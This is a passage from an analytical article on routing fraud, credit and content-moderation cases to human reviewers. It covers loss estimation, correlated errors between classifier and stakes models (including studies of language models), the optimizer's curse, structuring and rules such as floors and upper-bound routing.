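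The problem is using the transaction amount as the loss, not the rule itself. Höppner and colleagues call their costs a reasonable assumption, but point out that the method works with any others. For the €50 test payment from the captured account, the threshold is 20 percent if the bank uses the amount and less than 0.1 percent if it uses the €12,000 balance. If the fraud model gives the payment a 2 percent chance of fraud, someone will review it only if the bank uses the balance.

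### What a fivefold error does

The threshold is the fixed cost divided by the loss, so an estimate of the loss that is five times too low makes the threshold five times too high. Suppose a €1,000 payment would lead to a loss of €5,000 because the customer would send more. The bank should investigate if the probability of fraud is above 0.2 percent. If it uses the payment amount as its estimate of the loss, it investigates only above 1 percent, and such payments with a probability between 0.2 and 1 percent go through without review.

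The bank can also make the opposite mistake, assuming a loss of €5,000 when the real figure is €1,000. It then investigates once the chance of fraud reaches 0.2 percent, when it should wait until the chance reaches 1 percent.

| Error | Threshold used | Correct threshold | Most it can cost per payment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss estimated five times too low | 1% | 0.2% | €40 |
| Loss estimated five times too high | 0.2% | 1% | €8 |

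The €40 comes from a payment just below the 1 percent threshold, where a €10 investigation would have prevented an expected loss of almost €50. The €8 comes from a payment just above 0.2 percent, where the bank spends €10 to prevent an expected loss of €2.

Underestimates are therefore worse for any one payment, but overestimates may do more harm in total. Payments with a low probability of fraud vastly outnumber suspicious ones, so a lower threshold could send investigators far more cases than they can handle.

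A fivefold error in the probability of fraud would be as harmful as a fivefold error in the loss, because the rule uses only the product of the probability and the loss.

The effect is different if the bank has a fixed number of investigators and ranks payments by expected loss. As with reach forecasts, an error that is the same for every case leaves the order unchanged, but the order can change if some estimates are further off than others. The errors are uneven when the bank uses the payment amount as its estimate of the loss. That estimate is about right for an isolated transfer that nobody can recover, 20 times too high for the card payment and 240 times too low for the captured account.

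### Learning gift sizes from the people who gave

A bank that wants a better estimate of its expected loss than the transaction amount has to predict both the probability of a loss and its size, then multiply them. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) shows how to do this using data from a charity.

In 1997, Paralyzed Veterans of America, an American charity, ran a fundraising mailing. The data set, which became the basis of a well-known data-mining contest the following year, covers 191,779 people, of whom about 5 percent gave money. Each letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to someone if

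probability of giving × size of gift > $0.68.

The fraud rule also applies here, with the gift replacing the loss and the letter replacing the investigation. Unlike in the fraud case, the charity does not know the amount in advance, and its records include a gift for only one person in 20.

The two unknowns are also related. In *Mining Customer Value*, a later paper on the same data, Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that people who give large sums tend to give less often. Suppose one person has a 10 percent chance of giving $5 and another has a 2 percent chance of giving $50. The expected gift is 50 cents from the first, which is less than the cost of the letter, and $1 from the second. A charity that assumed an average gift of $15 for everyone would write to the first and skip the second. A bank that used one average loss for all frauds could likewise neglect a type of fraud that is rare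 but very expensive.

Predicting each person's gift separately solves this only if the predictions are good for people who rarely give, who have the fewest gifts on record. A model trained on donors learns mostly from people who often give small sums, but the charity has to apply it to everybody. This is a form of the selective labels problem, which economists call *sample selection bias*. James Heckman had studied it using women's wages, which are on record only for women who have jobs, and Zadrozny and Elkan adapted his Nobel Prize-winning work.

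Aurora's slides on the paper, also titled *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, set out the correction in two steps:

1. Estimate everyone's probability of giving.
2. Train a model of gift size on donors only, but include the estimated probability as an extra input.

The second step lets the model learn that, among people with similar past gifts, those who are less likely to give may give more when they do. Heckman used linear models for both steps and put a transformed version of the probability into the second. Zadrozny and Elkan allowed more flexible models, such as decision trees for the probability. Their gift model had three inputs: a person's last gift, average gift in response to the last 22 mailings, and estimated probability of giving.

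The uncorrected error can be large. *4.5 Prediction*, a chapter of a master's thesis on the same data, describes a model trained only on donors. Its median predicted gift was $30.70, almost double the median in the full training data, but it predicted no gift above $82.10, even though some donors gave more. A model can evidently predict too much for typical people and too little for the largest donors, who matter most.

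Like other adjustments for selection, the correction works poorly when an unrecorded factor, such as a recent inheritance, makes someone both more likely to give and likely to give more. Heckman's original method can account for such factors, but only under strong assumptions about how they are distributed.

Wang and colleagues list the profit that different methods made on 96,367 people whose records had been held back for testing:

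| Method | Profit |
|---|---|
| Write to everyone | $10,548 |
| Best version of MetaCost | $14,113 |
| Contest winner | $14,712 |
| Zadrozny and Elkan's best version | $15,329 |
| Wang and colleagues | $20,693 |
| Maximum possible | $72,776 |

MetaCost is an older method designed for costs that are known in advance and the same for everyone. Zadrozny and Elkan calculated that a difference had to be at least $1,090 to be statistically significant. Their best result beat MetaCost's by $1,216, which is significant, but its $617 lead over the contest winner's is not. They tested their method and MetaCost with five ways of estimating probabilities, and theirs did better each time, by between $981 and $2,878.

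According to Wang and colleagues, both methods used the improved estimates of probabilities and gifts, so the comparison mainly tests how each method turned those estimates into decisions. The gains therefore do not show how much the selection correction contributed.

Wang and colleagues did better by considering money earlier in the process. They searched for combinations of characteristics that were common among donors, then kept or discarded each combination according to the profit it was likely to bring. Their method called for fewer than half as many letters as the contest winner's and made 41 percent more money, but this was still only 28 percent of the maximum.

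A bank has the same selection problem, because it sees the full loss only for frauds it failed to stop. It could copy the two steps by estimating the chance that a fraud gets through and using that estimate as an input when predicting the loss. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* later extended the analysis to classifiers in general. But no correction will help much with a type of fraud the bank always blocks, just as none helps with posts a platform always removes at once.

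### The three parts of a credit loss

Lenders have long divided the loss on a loan into parts that they can estimate separately:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × share lost

Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when they stop paying. Loss given default is the fraction of that debt the lender never gets back.

A lender might expect a credit card with a limit of €10,000 and a current balance of €2,000 to carry a debt of €7,000 at default, because people in financial trouble often borrow more before they default. If the probability of default is 3 percent and the lender would lose 60 percent of the debt, the expected loss is 0.03 × €7,000 × 0.6 = €126, compared with €36 if the lender used the current balance.

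The same division works for payments. The captured account has an exposure of up to €12,000, not €50. The disputed card payment has an exposure of €8,000, but the bank loses only 5 percent of it. Anyone who treats the payment amount as the loss assumes that the exposure is always the payment itself and that all of it is always lost.

Splitting the estimate lets the lender check each part against its own records, but errors in the parts multiply. If all three parts are too low by a factor of 1.7, the expected loss is too low by a factor of almost five. The parts may also rise together. In a housing slump, more borrowers default and their houses sell for less, so multiplying the average probability by the average share lost gives too low a figure. The reach models had the same problem when violating posts spread further than other posts.

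The share of a debt that will be lost is particularly hard to predict, because lenders tend to lose either very little or almost everything. One borrower may miss several payments, then find a new job and repay in full, while another disappears and leaves nothing to sell. Suppose that out of 100 defaulted loans, a lender loses 5 percent of the debt on 60, half on 10 and 95 percent on 30. A model that predicts the average loss of 36.5 percent for every loan will get the total right if the loans are similar in size, but it will be off by more than 30 percentage points on 90 of them.

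This also makes the usual measure of accuracy, the share of variance explained, look very low. Suppose every defaulted loan loses either nothing or everything, and a model correctly sorts the loans into two equal groups, one with a 20 percent chance of total loss and the other with a 40 percent chance. This helps a lender with few staff, since reviewing a loan in the second group protects twice as much money on average. Yet the model explains less than 5 percent of the variance. A model with a low score may therefore still be useful for routing. Good predictions for a whole portfolio also don't prove that a model can pick out the worst loans. Bakshy and colleagues' study of tweets found a similar gap between predictions for groups and for individuals.

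One way to handle the clusters is to predict first whether a loss will be near zero or near total, and then its exact size. This also gives a reviewer more information than the expected loss alone, which is the same for a certain loss of 40 percent and a 40 percent chance of losing everything, though a reviewer might handle the two differently.

Lenders can spend years recovering a debt, so the final share lost on many recent defaults is still unknown. If a lender trains its model only on closed cases, the training data will consist mostly of cases that settled quickly, which is another example of sample selection bias.

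### Predicting the loss or training on the decision

The approach so far has been to predict the probability and the loss as accurately as possible and then apply a rule. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) call this *predict-then-optimize* and argue that the real goal is good decisions rather than accurate predictions. They propose judging a prediction by its decision error, which is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one.

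For example, suppose an investigator has time to stop only one of two frauds, which would lose the bank €900 and €1,000. A model that predicts losses of €5,000 and €6,000 is off by thousands of euros but still ranks the larger fraud first. If another model predicts €960 and €940, each estimate is off by only €60, but an investigator who follows it would stop the smaller fraud, and the bank would lose an extra €100.

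Training a model directly on decision error is difficult because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally flips it. Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a smoother substitute for decision error. In their experiments on finding the shortest route through a network, the advantage of their method grew as the model became too simple for the data. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a straight-line model trained their way even beat a random forest, which is a much more flexible method.

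Höppner and colleagues also trained models on cost and compared them with ordinary models that used the same payment-specific thresholds. On 31,763 payments from a large bank, training on cost saved an extra €0.62 per payment with logistic regression (a simple linear method) and €3.25 with boosted decision trees. They note that a bank may process over 100,000 transactions a day, so even €0.62 per payment would add up to a large sum. However, 1.6 percent of the payments in this data set were fraudulent, about nine times the share in the card data, so the saving per payment would probably be much smaller on a bank's ordinary payments.

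The cost-trained logistic regression saved the most money on the bank's data but had the worst F1 score, so a bank that chose its model by F1 would have rejected it. F1 is a standard measure that combines missed frauds and false alarms without weighting them by cost.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* and got a less favorable result. They used nine public data sets on fraud, credit, marketing and customer cancellations. They trained three types of model, with and without taking costs into account, and tried nine ways of setting the threshold. The table shows average savings as a share of the cost of the cheaper blanket policy (acting on every case or on none).

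| Model | Trained without costs, 50% threshold | Trained without costs, threshold for each case | Trained on cost, 50% threshold | Trained on cost, threshold for each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Neural network | 12% | 41% | 34% | 36% |
| Boosted trees | 13% | 41% | 38% | 39% |

Ignoring costs altogether was a serious mistake. But once an ordinary model used the right threshold for each case, training on cost helped only logistic regression. This fits with Elmachtoub and Grigas's finding that such training helps when a model is too simple. A single threshold based on average costs did worse than a separate threshold for each case, saving 29 percent with ordinary logistic regression and 35 percent with the other two models.

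The researchers also tried giving expensive cases more weight during training. This saved only 13 percent with a neural network and a separate threshold for each case. The weighting had already inflated the model's probabilities, so applying the thresholds counted the costs twice. Calibrating the probabilities before applying the thresholds raised the savings to 36 percent.

For a bank that is unsure about its loss estimates, these results favor keeping the two stages separate. Suppose the bank discovers that it recovers much less from instant transfers than it thought. If its fraud model produces ordinary probabilities, it can put the new figure into the threshold the same day. If the model was trained on the old costs, the bank would have to retrain it. The outputs of the cost-trained models were also poor as probabilities until the researchers recalibrated them.

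The case for combining the stages is stronger when review time is scarce. In *A New Perspective on Classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) assumed that staff could handle only a limited and uncertain number of cases, typically about 100. They trained a model to rank the most profitable cases first and tested it on 14 data sets, three of them about fraud. It scored 0.36 on their measure of expected profit, compared with 0.29 for a classifier trained on cost and 0.21 for an ordinary one.

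The ordinary classifier's ranking had almost no correlation with the money at stake, which suggests that it ordered cases by probability alone. If so, the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of ranking cases by the ordinary probability multiplied by the payoff. This method needs no special training, and a version using thresholds did well in the other study.

Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that training on decisions is effective but often requires solving the whole decision problem repeatedly. They propose a form of regression that takes costs into account instead. Repeated solving takes the most computation for complicated problems such as planning routes, and very little for a bank that only compares each payment with a threshold.

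Uncertain costs are a bigger concern for banks. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, studied how to train a classifier when the costs of its mistakes are not known exactly. Compared with standard training, a family of training objectives called Beta losses reduced the cost of errors and improved ordinary accuracy. If that holds on payment data, a bank could get some of the benefit of training on cost without committing to one estimate of the loss.

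The fraud tests by Höppner, Vanderschueren and their colleagues all set the cost of a missed fraud equal to the amount of the payment instead of predicting the loss, so they don't show which approach works better when that figure is wrong. Training on cost could be particularly harmful in that case. If investigating a payment has a fixed cost of €10, Höppner and colleagues' formula lowers the score of any fraud under €10 during training, just as it does for a genuine payment, because investigating it would cost more than it appears to save. An ordinary model can still give a thief's €5 test payment a high probability of fraud, which the bank can multiply by the account balance to estimate the expected loss.

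## How an error in the stakes score becomes a confident error

When a thief makes a €5 test payment, a bank that multiplies the probability of fraud by the payment amount gets an expected loss of at most €5, even if its fraud model is certain, so nobody investigates. The bank wanted the stakes score to catch the primary classifier's confident errors, but the score has introduced another one. The risk of this happening depends on how the organization uses the score.

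### Gates and multipliers

In a *gate* design, the stakes score alone determines whether a person looks at a case. A bank that reviews every payment above €10,000 has a gate. In a *multiplier* design, software multiplies the score by the classifier's probability, and people review the cases with the highest products.

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* describes three ways of ranking posts. LinkedIn has ranked them by probability of violation alone, with no stakes score. Meta has multiplied that probability by the number of views in the last period. A third method, considered in work on simulating Meta's queue, multiplies the probability by predicted remaining views. According to the paper, this third method can favor posts that might go extremely viral but probably break no rule.

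Suppose a post has a 0.5 chance of violating and will get 40,000 views. One platform has a gate that sends every post with more than 10,000 predicted views to a reviewer. Another uses a multiplier and reviews posts whose chance of violating times predicted views is above 5,000.

| Error | Probability used | Views used | Gate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 40,000 | Reviewed | 20,000: reviewed |
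| Views five times too low | 0.5 | 8,000 | Missed | 4,000: missed |
| Probability five times too low | 0.1 | 40,000 | Reviewed | 4,000: missed |
| Both 2.5 times too low | 0.2 | 16,000 | Reviewed | 3,200: missed |

The gate does not use the classifier's output, so neither the classifier's errors nor its uncertainty affects which posts the gate sends to review. When the view forecast is too low, the gate misses a post that routing by uncertainty would have sent to a person.

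With the multiplier, a large error in either number can keep a post from being reviewed. Two moderate errors can do the same, as in the last row, where either error alone would have left the product at 8,000, high enough for a review. One advantage of the multiplier is that a high probability can make up for a low forecast. A post with a 0.9 chance of violating and a forecast of 8,000 views scores 7,200 and gets a review, but it would not get one under the gate.

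In both designs, an error matters only if it moves a case across the cutoff. If the forecast is 500,000 views and the post gets a million, a reviewer sees it anyway. If the forecast is 9,000 and the post gets 11,000, an error of 2,000 views keeps the gate closed.

### A score without a margin of error

A classifier's probability gives some indication of how uncertain a prediction is, with values near 0.5 being the least certain. A forecast of 200 views gives no such indication, because it could be based on years of similar posts by the same account or be a guess about an account opened this morning.

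Leaving out the doubt can also put posts in the wrong order. Suppose posts X and Y are equally likely to break the rules, and each has a forecast with a median and a log-spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of views. If the logarithm follows a bell curve, then

mean views = median views × e^(log-spread² / 2).

| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median views | 10,000 | 4,000 |
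| Log-spread | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean views | 11,300 | 29,600 |
| Chance of more than 100,000 views | About 2 in a million | 5% |

A model trained on the logarithm of views in effect ranks by the median, so it puts X first. But Y will get 2.6 times as many views on average, almost entirely because it has a small chance of reaching a very large audience.

An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the mistake. X will get more views than Y about two times out of three, so putting X first would usually score better on a measure that counts correctly ordered pairs, like the rank correlation in Meta's tests of its reach model. But that order is wrong for preventing the most views of violating posts.

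A uniform correction would not help, because the model has to estimate a separate log-spread for each post and the mean is very sensitive to it. Y's mean would be 12,300 views with a log-spread of 1.5 and 91,000 with a log-spread of 2.5.

A model that predicts the mean directly doesn't need the conversion, but it depends on a few extreme cases. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems* trained such a model on YouTube videos, and one extremely viral video in the training set raised the typical error on the training videos to 4.0 million views, more than double the error on the test videos.

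The log-spread is usually largest when the least information is available, as with a new account or an unfamiliar topic. Ranking by the median therefore places posts too low when their estimates are least reliable.

### When both models miss the same case

Suppose an organization handles 1,000 grave cases, and the primary classifier gets 50 of them wrong with high confidence. A gate based on stakes is the only other safeguard. The stakes model catches 66 percent of grave cases, about the share of critically ill patients whom nurses in the Kaiser study put in the top two levels.

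If the two models' errors are independent, the stakes model also catches 66 percent of the 50 cases that the classifier gets wrong, and 17 go unseen. But if it catches only 30 percent of them, 35 go unseen.

The stakes model's overall accuracy can be the same in both situations. It could correctly score 15 of the 50 cases the classifier gets wrong and 645 of the other 950, which is still 660 out of 1,000. An organization that tests the stakes model by itself would not find out that the number of unseen errors had doubled.

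Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models are wrong on the same case:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. In this example, p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.34.

| Correlation between errors | Unseen errors out of 50 |
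|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 0.17 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 43 |
| 0.32 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

A correlation of 0.17, though weak by most standards, doubles the number of unseen errors here. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on whether statements were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Those models all had the same task, while a classifier and a stakes model have different ones, so the figure of 43 is not a prediction for any real system.

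### Why the errors coincide

One reason is shared inputs. For example, some heart drugs keep a patient's pulse slow even during serious bleeding. If the models that predict diagnosis and urgency both use the pulse, both will underestimate the danger.

Shared training data can have the same effect. A reach model trained on violent videos whose records end when the videos were removed forecasts low reach even for the few violent videos that the classifier misses.

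New kinds of cases are a problem for both models even if the models share nothing. When a new scam appears, the fraud model has no examples of it, and the loss model has no record of how much money its victims go on to send.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested how shared training data affects models that do different jobs. One of their data sets, 1,000 German credit contracts, is close to the situation here. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the amount was above 2,000. The researchers trained the two models either on the same contracts or on separate random sets. They then divided the share of people both models got wrong by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the example of the 50 errors, this ratio would be 35/17, or about 2.

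Across three data sets and four types of model, training on the same data generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so tests of each model alone would have missed the effect. The effect shrank as the training sets grew. For one data set, the researchers averaged the results by racial group and found almost no excess, even though the models were failing the same individuals. The results were mixed when they built models for different tasks on the same large pretrained model. On photos of faces, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those that shared a pretrained model.

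Different language models tend to make the same errors, which matters for organizations that use one model to classify cases and another to judge the stakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 percent with a finer measure of difficulty.

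Stakes scores are numbers, so forecasting is a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event nobody could foresee counts as an error for every forecaster, but this is also true of human forecasters.

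Buying the two models from different companies does not help much. Using one way of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models of different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another way of reading the activity, it was slightly higher. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family. More accurate models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues found that their errors are also more alike, even across companies.

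### Must a second model help?

Even a poor stakes model is better than none if it only adds reviews, since catching 15 of the 50 errors with the gate is better than catching none. But many systems also use the stakes model to remove reviews.

Suppose the classifier was unsure about 20 of its 50 errors and confident about the other 30. The stakes model catches 66 percent of each group.

| A person reviews the case if | Unseen errors out of 50 |
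|---|---|
| The classifier is unsure | 30 |
| The stakes score is high | 17 |
| Either is true | 10 |
| Both are true | 37 |

Requiring both conditions leaves more errors unseen than having no stakes model. A multiplier can have a similar effect, because a low stakes score pushes doubtful cases down the queue.

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, each one selected for its stakes displaces another. A stakes model that flags 30 percent of all cases and catches 30 percent of the classifier's errors does no better than random selection. The model is worth using only if it helps reviewers find serious errors faster than they would by using their time another way.

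The stakes model is most likely to avoid repeating the classifier's errors when it has information that the classifier lacks. Meta's reach model is promising because it depends mostly on view counts and facts about the page, and hardly at all on content. If the classifier misreads an insult, the view forecast will not necessarily be too low. A bank can similarly use the account balance, which doesn't depend on the fraud model's judgment. Shared errors are a greater concern when one language model reads a patient's symptoms and gives both a diagnosis and an urgency level.

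Models given different information may still make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that models with different errors may be possible in theory, but that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers aim for this difference.

Studies of combined models also suggest that the benefit depends on where the models fail, not on how many there are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that combining them rarely beat the best single model without a strong signal of which one to trust on each question. The gains came from models that failed on different questions. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1 percent. An organization that adds a third or fourth safeguard should therefore count how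 often all of them fail together, since checking them only in pairs can make the system look safer than it is.

However, voting results can understate how well routing would work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But on 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. A vote discards a correct minority answer, whereas a routing rule can send any disagreement to a person. That rule requires a great many reviews and still misses cases where all the models make the same mistake.

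### Why the top of the queue disappoints

Posts at the top of a queue tend to get fewer views than predicted, even if the forecasts are right on average. A post can get there because it will be popular or because its forecast happens to be too high, and selecting the highest forecasts selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which all the options are equally good and the estimates contain random errors. On average, the estimate for the best-looking of three options is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the estimate for the best-looking of 30 is too high by about two.

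The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises some of the original paper's simulated figures but confirms this pattern.

Suppose 900 posts will get 10,000 views each and another 90 will get 40,000 each. The forecast for each post has a one-third chance of being twice the true figure and a two-thirds chance of being half of it, so the forecasts for posts of either size are right on average.

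| Forecast | Posts | Posts that get 40,000 views | Average actual views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 30 | 30 | 40,000 |
| 20,000 | 360 | 60 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 600 | 0 | 10,000 |

If reviewers have time for 30 posts, they take those with a forecast of 80,000 views, which will actually get 40,000 each. A platform that added up the forecasts would report that 2.4 million views were at stake, twice the true number.

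Calibration removes this bias. The platform replaces each forecast with the average outcome of posts that received that forecast, so 80,000 becomes 40,000, 20,000 becomes 15,000, and 5,000 becomes 10,000. Smith and Winkler propose a similar remedy, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how large the true values usually are. They point out that estimates can be correct on average among cases with the same true value but too high or too low on average among cases with the same estimate, and a decision-maker knows only the estimate.

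In this example, calibration doesn't change the order of the posts, so reviewers would still choose the same 30, which was already the best choice available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a decision, which may itself be sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise notes that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option was chosen, not on its estimated value. If the number of reviewers is fixed, an overestimate does harm only if it changes the order. It does more damage when the organization compares the score with the cost of a review or uses it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

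The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain large random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

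A single correction for all cases would not solve this, because it would treat a reliable score of 60 the same as an unreliable one. The organization has to calibrate reliable and unreliable estimates separately, for example with one correction for established accounts and another for new ones. It also needs outcomes for cases across the whole range of scores, including cases nobody reviewed.

Even with perfect calibration, 60 of the 90 large posts would stay in the middle row. Only better information could separate them from the 300 small posts that have the same forecast.

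### What reviewers never see

In this example, every post the reviewers open has a forecast twice as high as it should be. They never reach the 60 large posts in the queue whose forecasts are too low.

In their experience, the model's forecasts seem too high. A manager might respond by halving all the forecasts, which would be right for the top 30 posts. But it would also cut the forecast for the 60 missed posts from 20,000 views to 10,000, a quarter of what they will actually get. If the platform uses a fixed cutoff, the change could exclude even more widely viewed posts from review.

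The record of reviewed cases is just as misleading about the classifier's 50 errors, because it includes only the serious errors that the stakes model caught. Whether the gate catches 33 of the 50 or only 15, the stakes model's success rate appears to be 100 percent. A worse stakes model even makes the classifier look better, because fewer of the classifier's errors are found.

Review does not reveal every overestimate either. A doctor can see that a patient rated as urgent is well, but once a moderator removes a post, no one can see how many people it would have reached. Only posts that stay up provide a fair test of the forecast.

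The organization discovers some underestimates after the harm is done, but it misses others because some victims never complain. It cannot reliably count the ones it misses unless it reviews some low-scoring cases at random.

### Deliberate understatement

People who want to avoid review can also lower the stakes score on purpose, often more easily than they can fool the classifier. In the United States, for example, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, a crime called structuring.

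Splitting a large payment into smaller ones also gets around a multiplier. With a €10 investigation cost, the fraud probability needed to trigger a review is 0.1 percent for one €10,000 payment but 1 percent for each of ten €1,000 payments. If the fraud model gives every payment a probability of 0.5 percent, only the single payment gets a review, although the same total leaves the account in both cases.

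The same approach works with posts. Five hundred copies of a message with 2,000 views each total a million views, but a gate set at 10,000 views per post lets all of them through. The view forecasts may be accurate, but the platform errs by scoring each post separately when the harm comes from the whole campaign.

The obvious defense is to add up the stakes of related cases before applying the cutoff. A bank can total the payments from one account or to one recipient over several days, and a platform can group posts with nearly the same text. The software has to detect the connection between cases, which the sender will try to hide. Grouping cases also catches innocent people, such as tenants who all pay the same landlord on the first of the month.

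Offenders who deliberately understate the stakes also make the two models' errors coincide. Someone who disguises a message to get it past the classifier also has reason to spread it over small accounts to keep the stakes score low. A correlation measured on accidental errors will therefore be too low for these cases. Stakes scores are harder to manipulate when they depend on facts the offender can't easily change, such as the balance of the victim's account.

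## Setting routing rules that allow for wrong stakes scores

A stakes score can be far too low with no sign that it is wrong, so a routing rule should allow for errors. The rule can send some kinds of cases to a person regardless of their scores, use a pessimistic estimate instead of a typical one, or update the scores as evidence arrives. An organization can also hold a case until someone has reviewed it. Each of these measures adds review time, delay, or both.

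To compare the costs, suppose a platform's software flags 100,000 posts a day and its reviewers can read 10,000 of them.

### Floors

A *floor* is a rule that sends every case of a certain kind to human review, whatever its stakes score. If 1 percent of the flagged posts are threats against a named person, a floor for those threats takes 1,000 reviews a day, a tenth of the platform's capacity. The platform can predict this workload, and each threat is reviewed even if the forecast of its views is wrong.

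Adding a constant to the forecast, as in Meta's integrity value, is a weaker kind of floor. It changes the order of the queue without adding reviews, so it cannot guarantee that anyone reaches a given post. If a severe post counts *s* times as much as a mild one, a severe post with a forecast of zero stays ahead as long as

mild post's forecast < (s − 1) × constant.

With a constant of 5,000 and severities of 10 and 1, the severe post stays ahead of mild posts with forecasts up to 45,000 views, but a mild post with a forecast of 60,000 would overtake it.

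A floor works only if the software recognizes the kind of case. A rule that a person must review all threats won't catch a threat that the primary classifier labels as a joke. Floors are safer when they depend on plain facts, such as a user having reported the post as a threat. For the man with diabetes who waited an hour with low blood sugar, that fact was his insulin use. A nurse who gave a simple finger-prick blood sugar test to every weak or lightheaded patient on insulin would have found the problem when he arrived.

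Floors work badly during surges. If a riot raises the number of threats tenfold, reviewing the threats alone takes up the whole day's capacity. Lykouris and Weng object to fixed thresholds partly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. Under their rule, a post goes to review only if a reviewer could prevent more loss than delaying other posts would cause. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the standard for review rises as the queue grows.

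The preventable loss depends on how much the posts in a group differ. Suppose 95 percent of the posts in one group are each worth 1 unit to their viewers, and 5 percent each do 15 units of harm. Leaving the whole group up loses 0.75 units per post and removing it loses 0.95, so software on its own would leave the posts up. A reviewer who can tell them apart prevents the loss of 0.75 units per post. In a borderline group, where half the posts do 0.1 units of harm and half are worth 0.1, a review prevents a loss of only 0.05. Time spent reviewing the mostly harmless group therefore prevents 15 times as much loss.

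A floor overrides this kind of comparison, which is acceptable for a few grave, uncommon kinds of case. But a platform that keeps adding floors will eventually have no reviewers left for other cases.

### Routing on an upper bound

Where no floor applies, the platform can route on a high estimate of views instead of the median. If the logarithm of views follows a bell curve,

90th percentile = median × e^(1.28 × log-spread).

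With a log-spread of 1.5, the 90th percentile is about 6.8 times the median. A rule that sends every post with a 90th percentile above 10,000 views to review therefore covers every post with a median forecast above about 1,460 views.

The amount of extra review work depends on how many posts lie between the two cutoffs. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 flagged posts have a median forecast above 10,000 views, and the number of posts above a given forecast doubles each time the forecast halves, down to a minimum of 200 views. If every forecast has a log-spread of 1.5, about 5,800 posts will actually pass 10,000 views.

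| Estimate used for routing | Median forecast needed | Reviews a day | Share of the 5,800 posts found | Extra reviews per extra post found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10,000 | 2,000 | 24% | |
| 80th percentile | 2,830 | 7,100 | 52% | 3 |
| 90th percentile | 1,460 | 13,700 | 68% | 7 |
| 95th percentile | 850 | 23,600 | 80% | 14 |
| 99th percentile | 305 | 65,500 | 96% | 44 |

Routing on each post's median forecast misses three quarters of the widely viewed posts, because many of them come from the large pool of posts with modest forecasts, each of which has a small chance of spreading widely. Routing on the 80th percentile more than doubles the share found and stays within the platform's limit of 10,000 reviews. The 90th percentile exceeds that limit, and each further increase in the percentile adds less to the share found.

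In this example, using the upper bound has the same effect as lowering the cutoff on the median, because every forecast is equally uncertain. The upper bound changes the order of the queue only when some forecasts are more uncertain than others. Earlier, post X had a median forecast of 10,000 views and a log-spread of 0.5, while post Y had a median of 4,000 and a log-spread of 2. Their 90th percentiles are about 19,000 and 52,000, so the upper bound puts Y first, as the mean does. A platform with a fixed number of reviewers benefits from the upper bound only when it changes the order of the queue.

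An upper bound can also miss a rare jump. The new insult from a small account had a 95 percent chance of about 1,000 further views and a 5 percent chance of 3,000,000. The 90th percentile for further views is therefore about 1,000, even though the mean is 150,950. The mean is the better guide when the platform can estimate it well.

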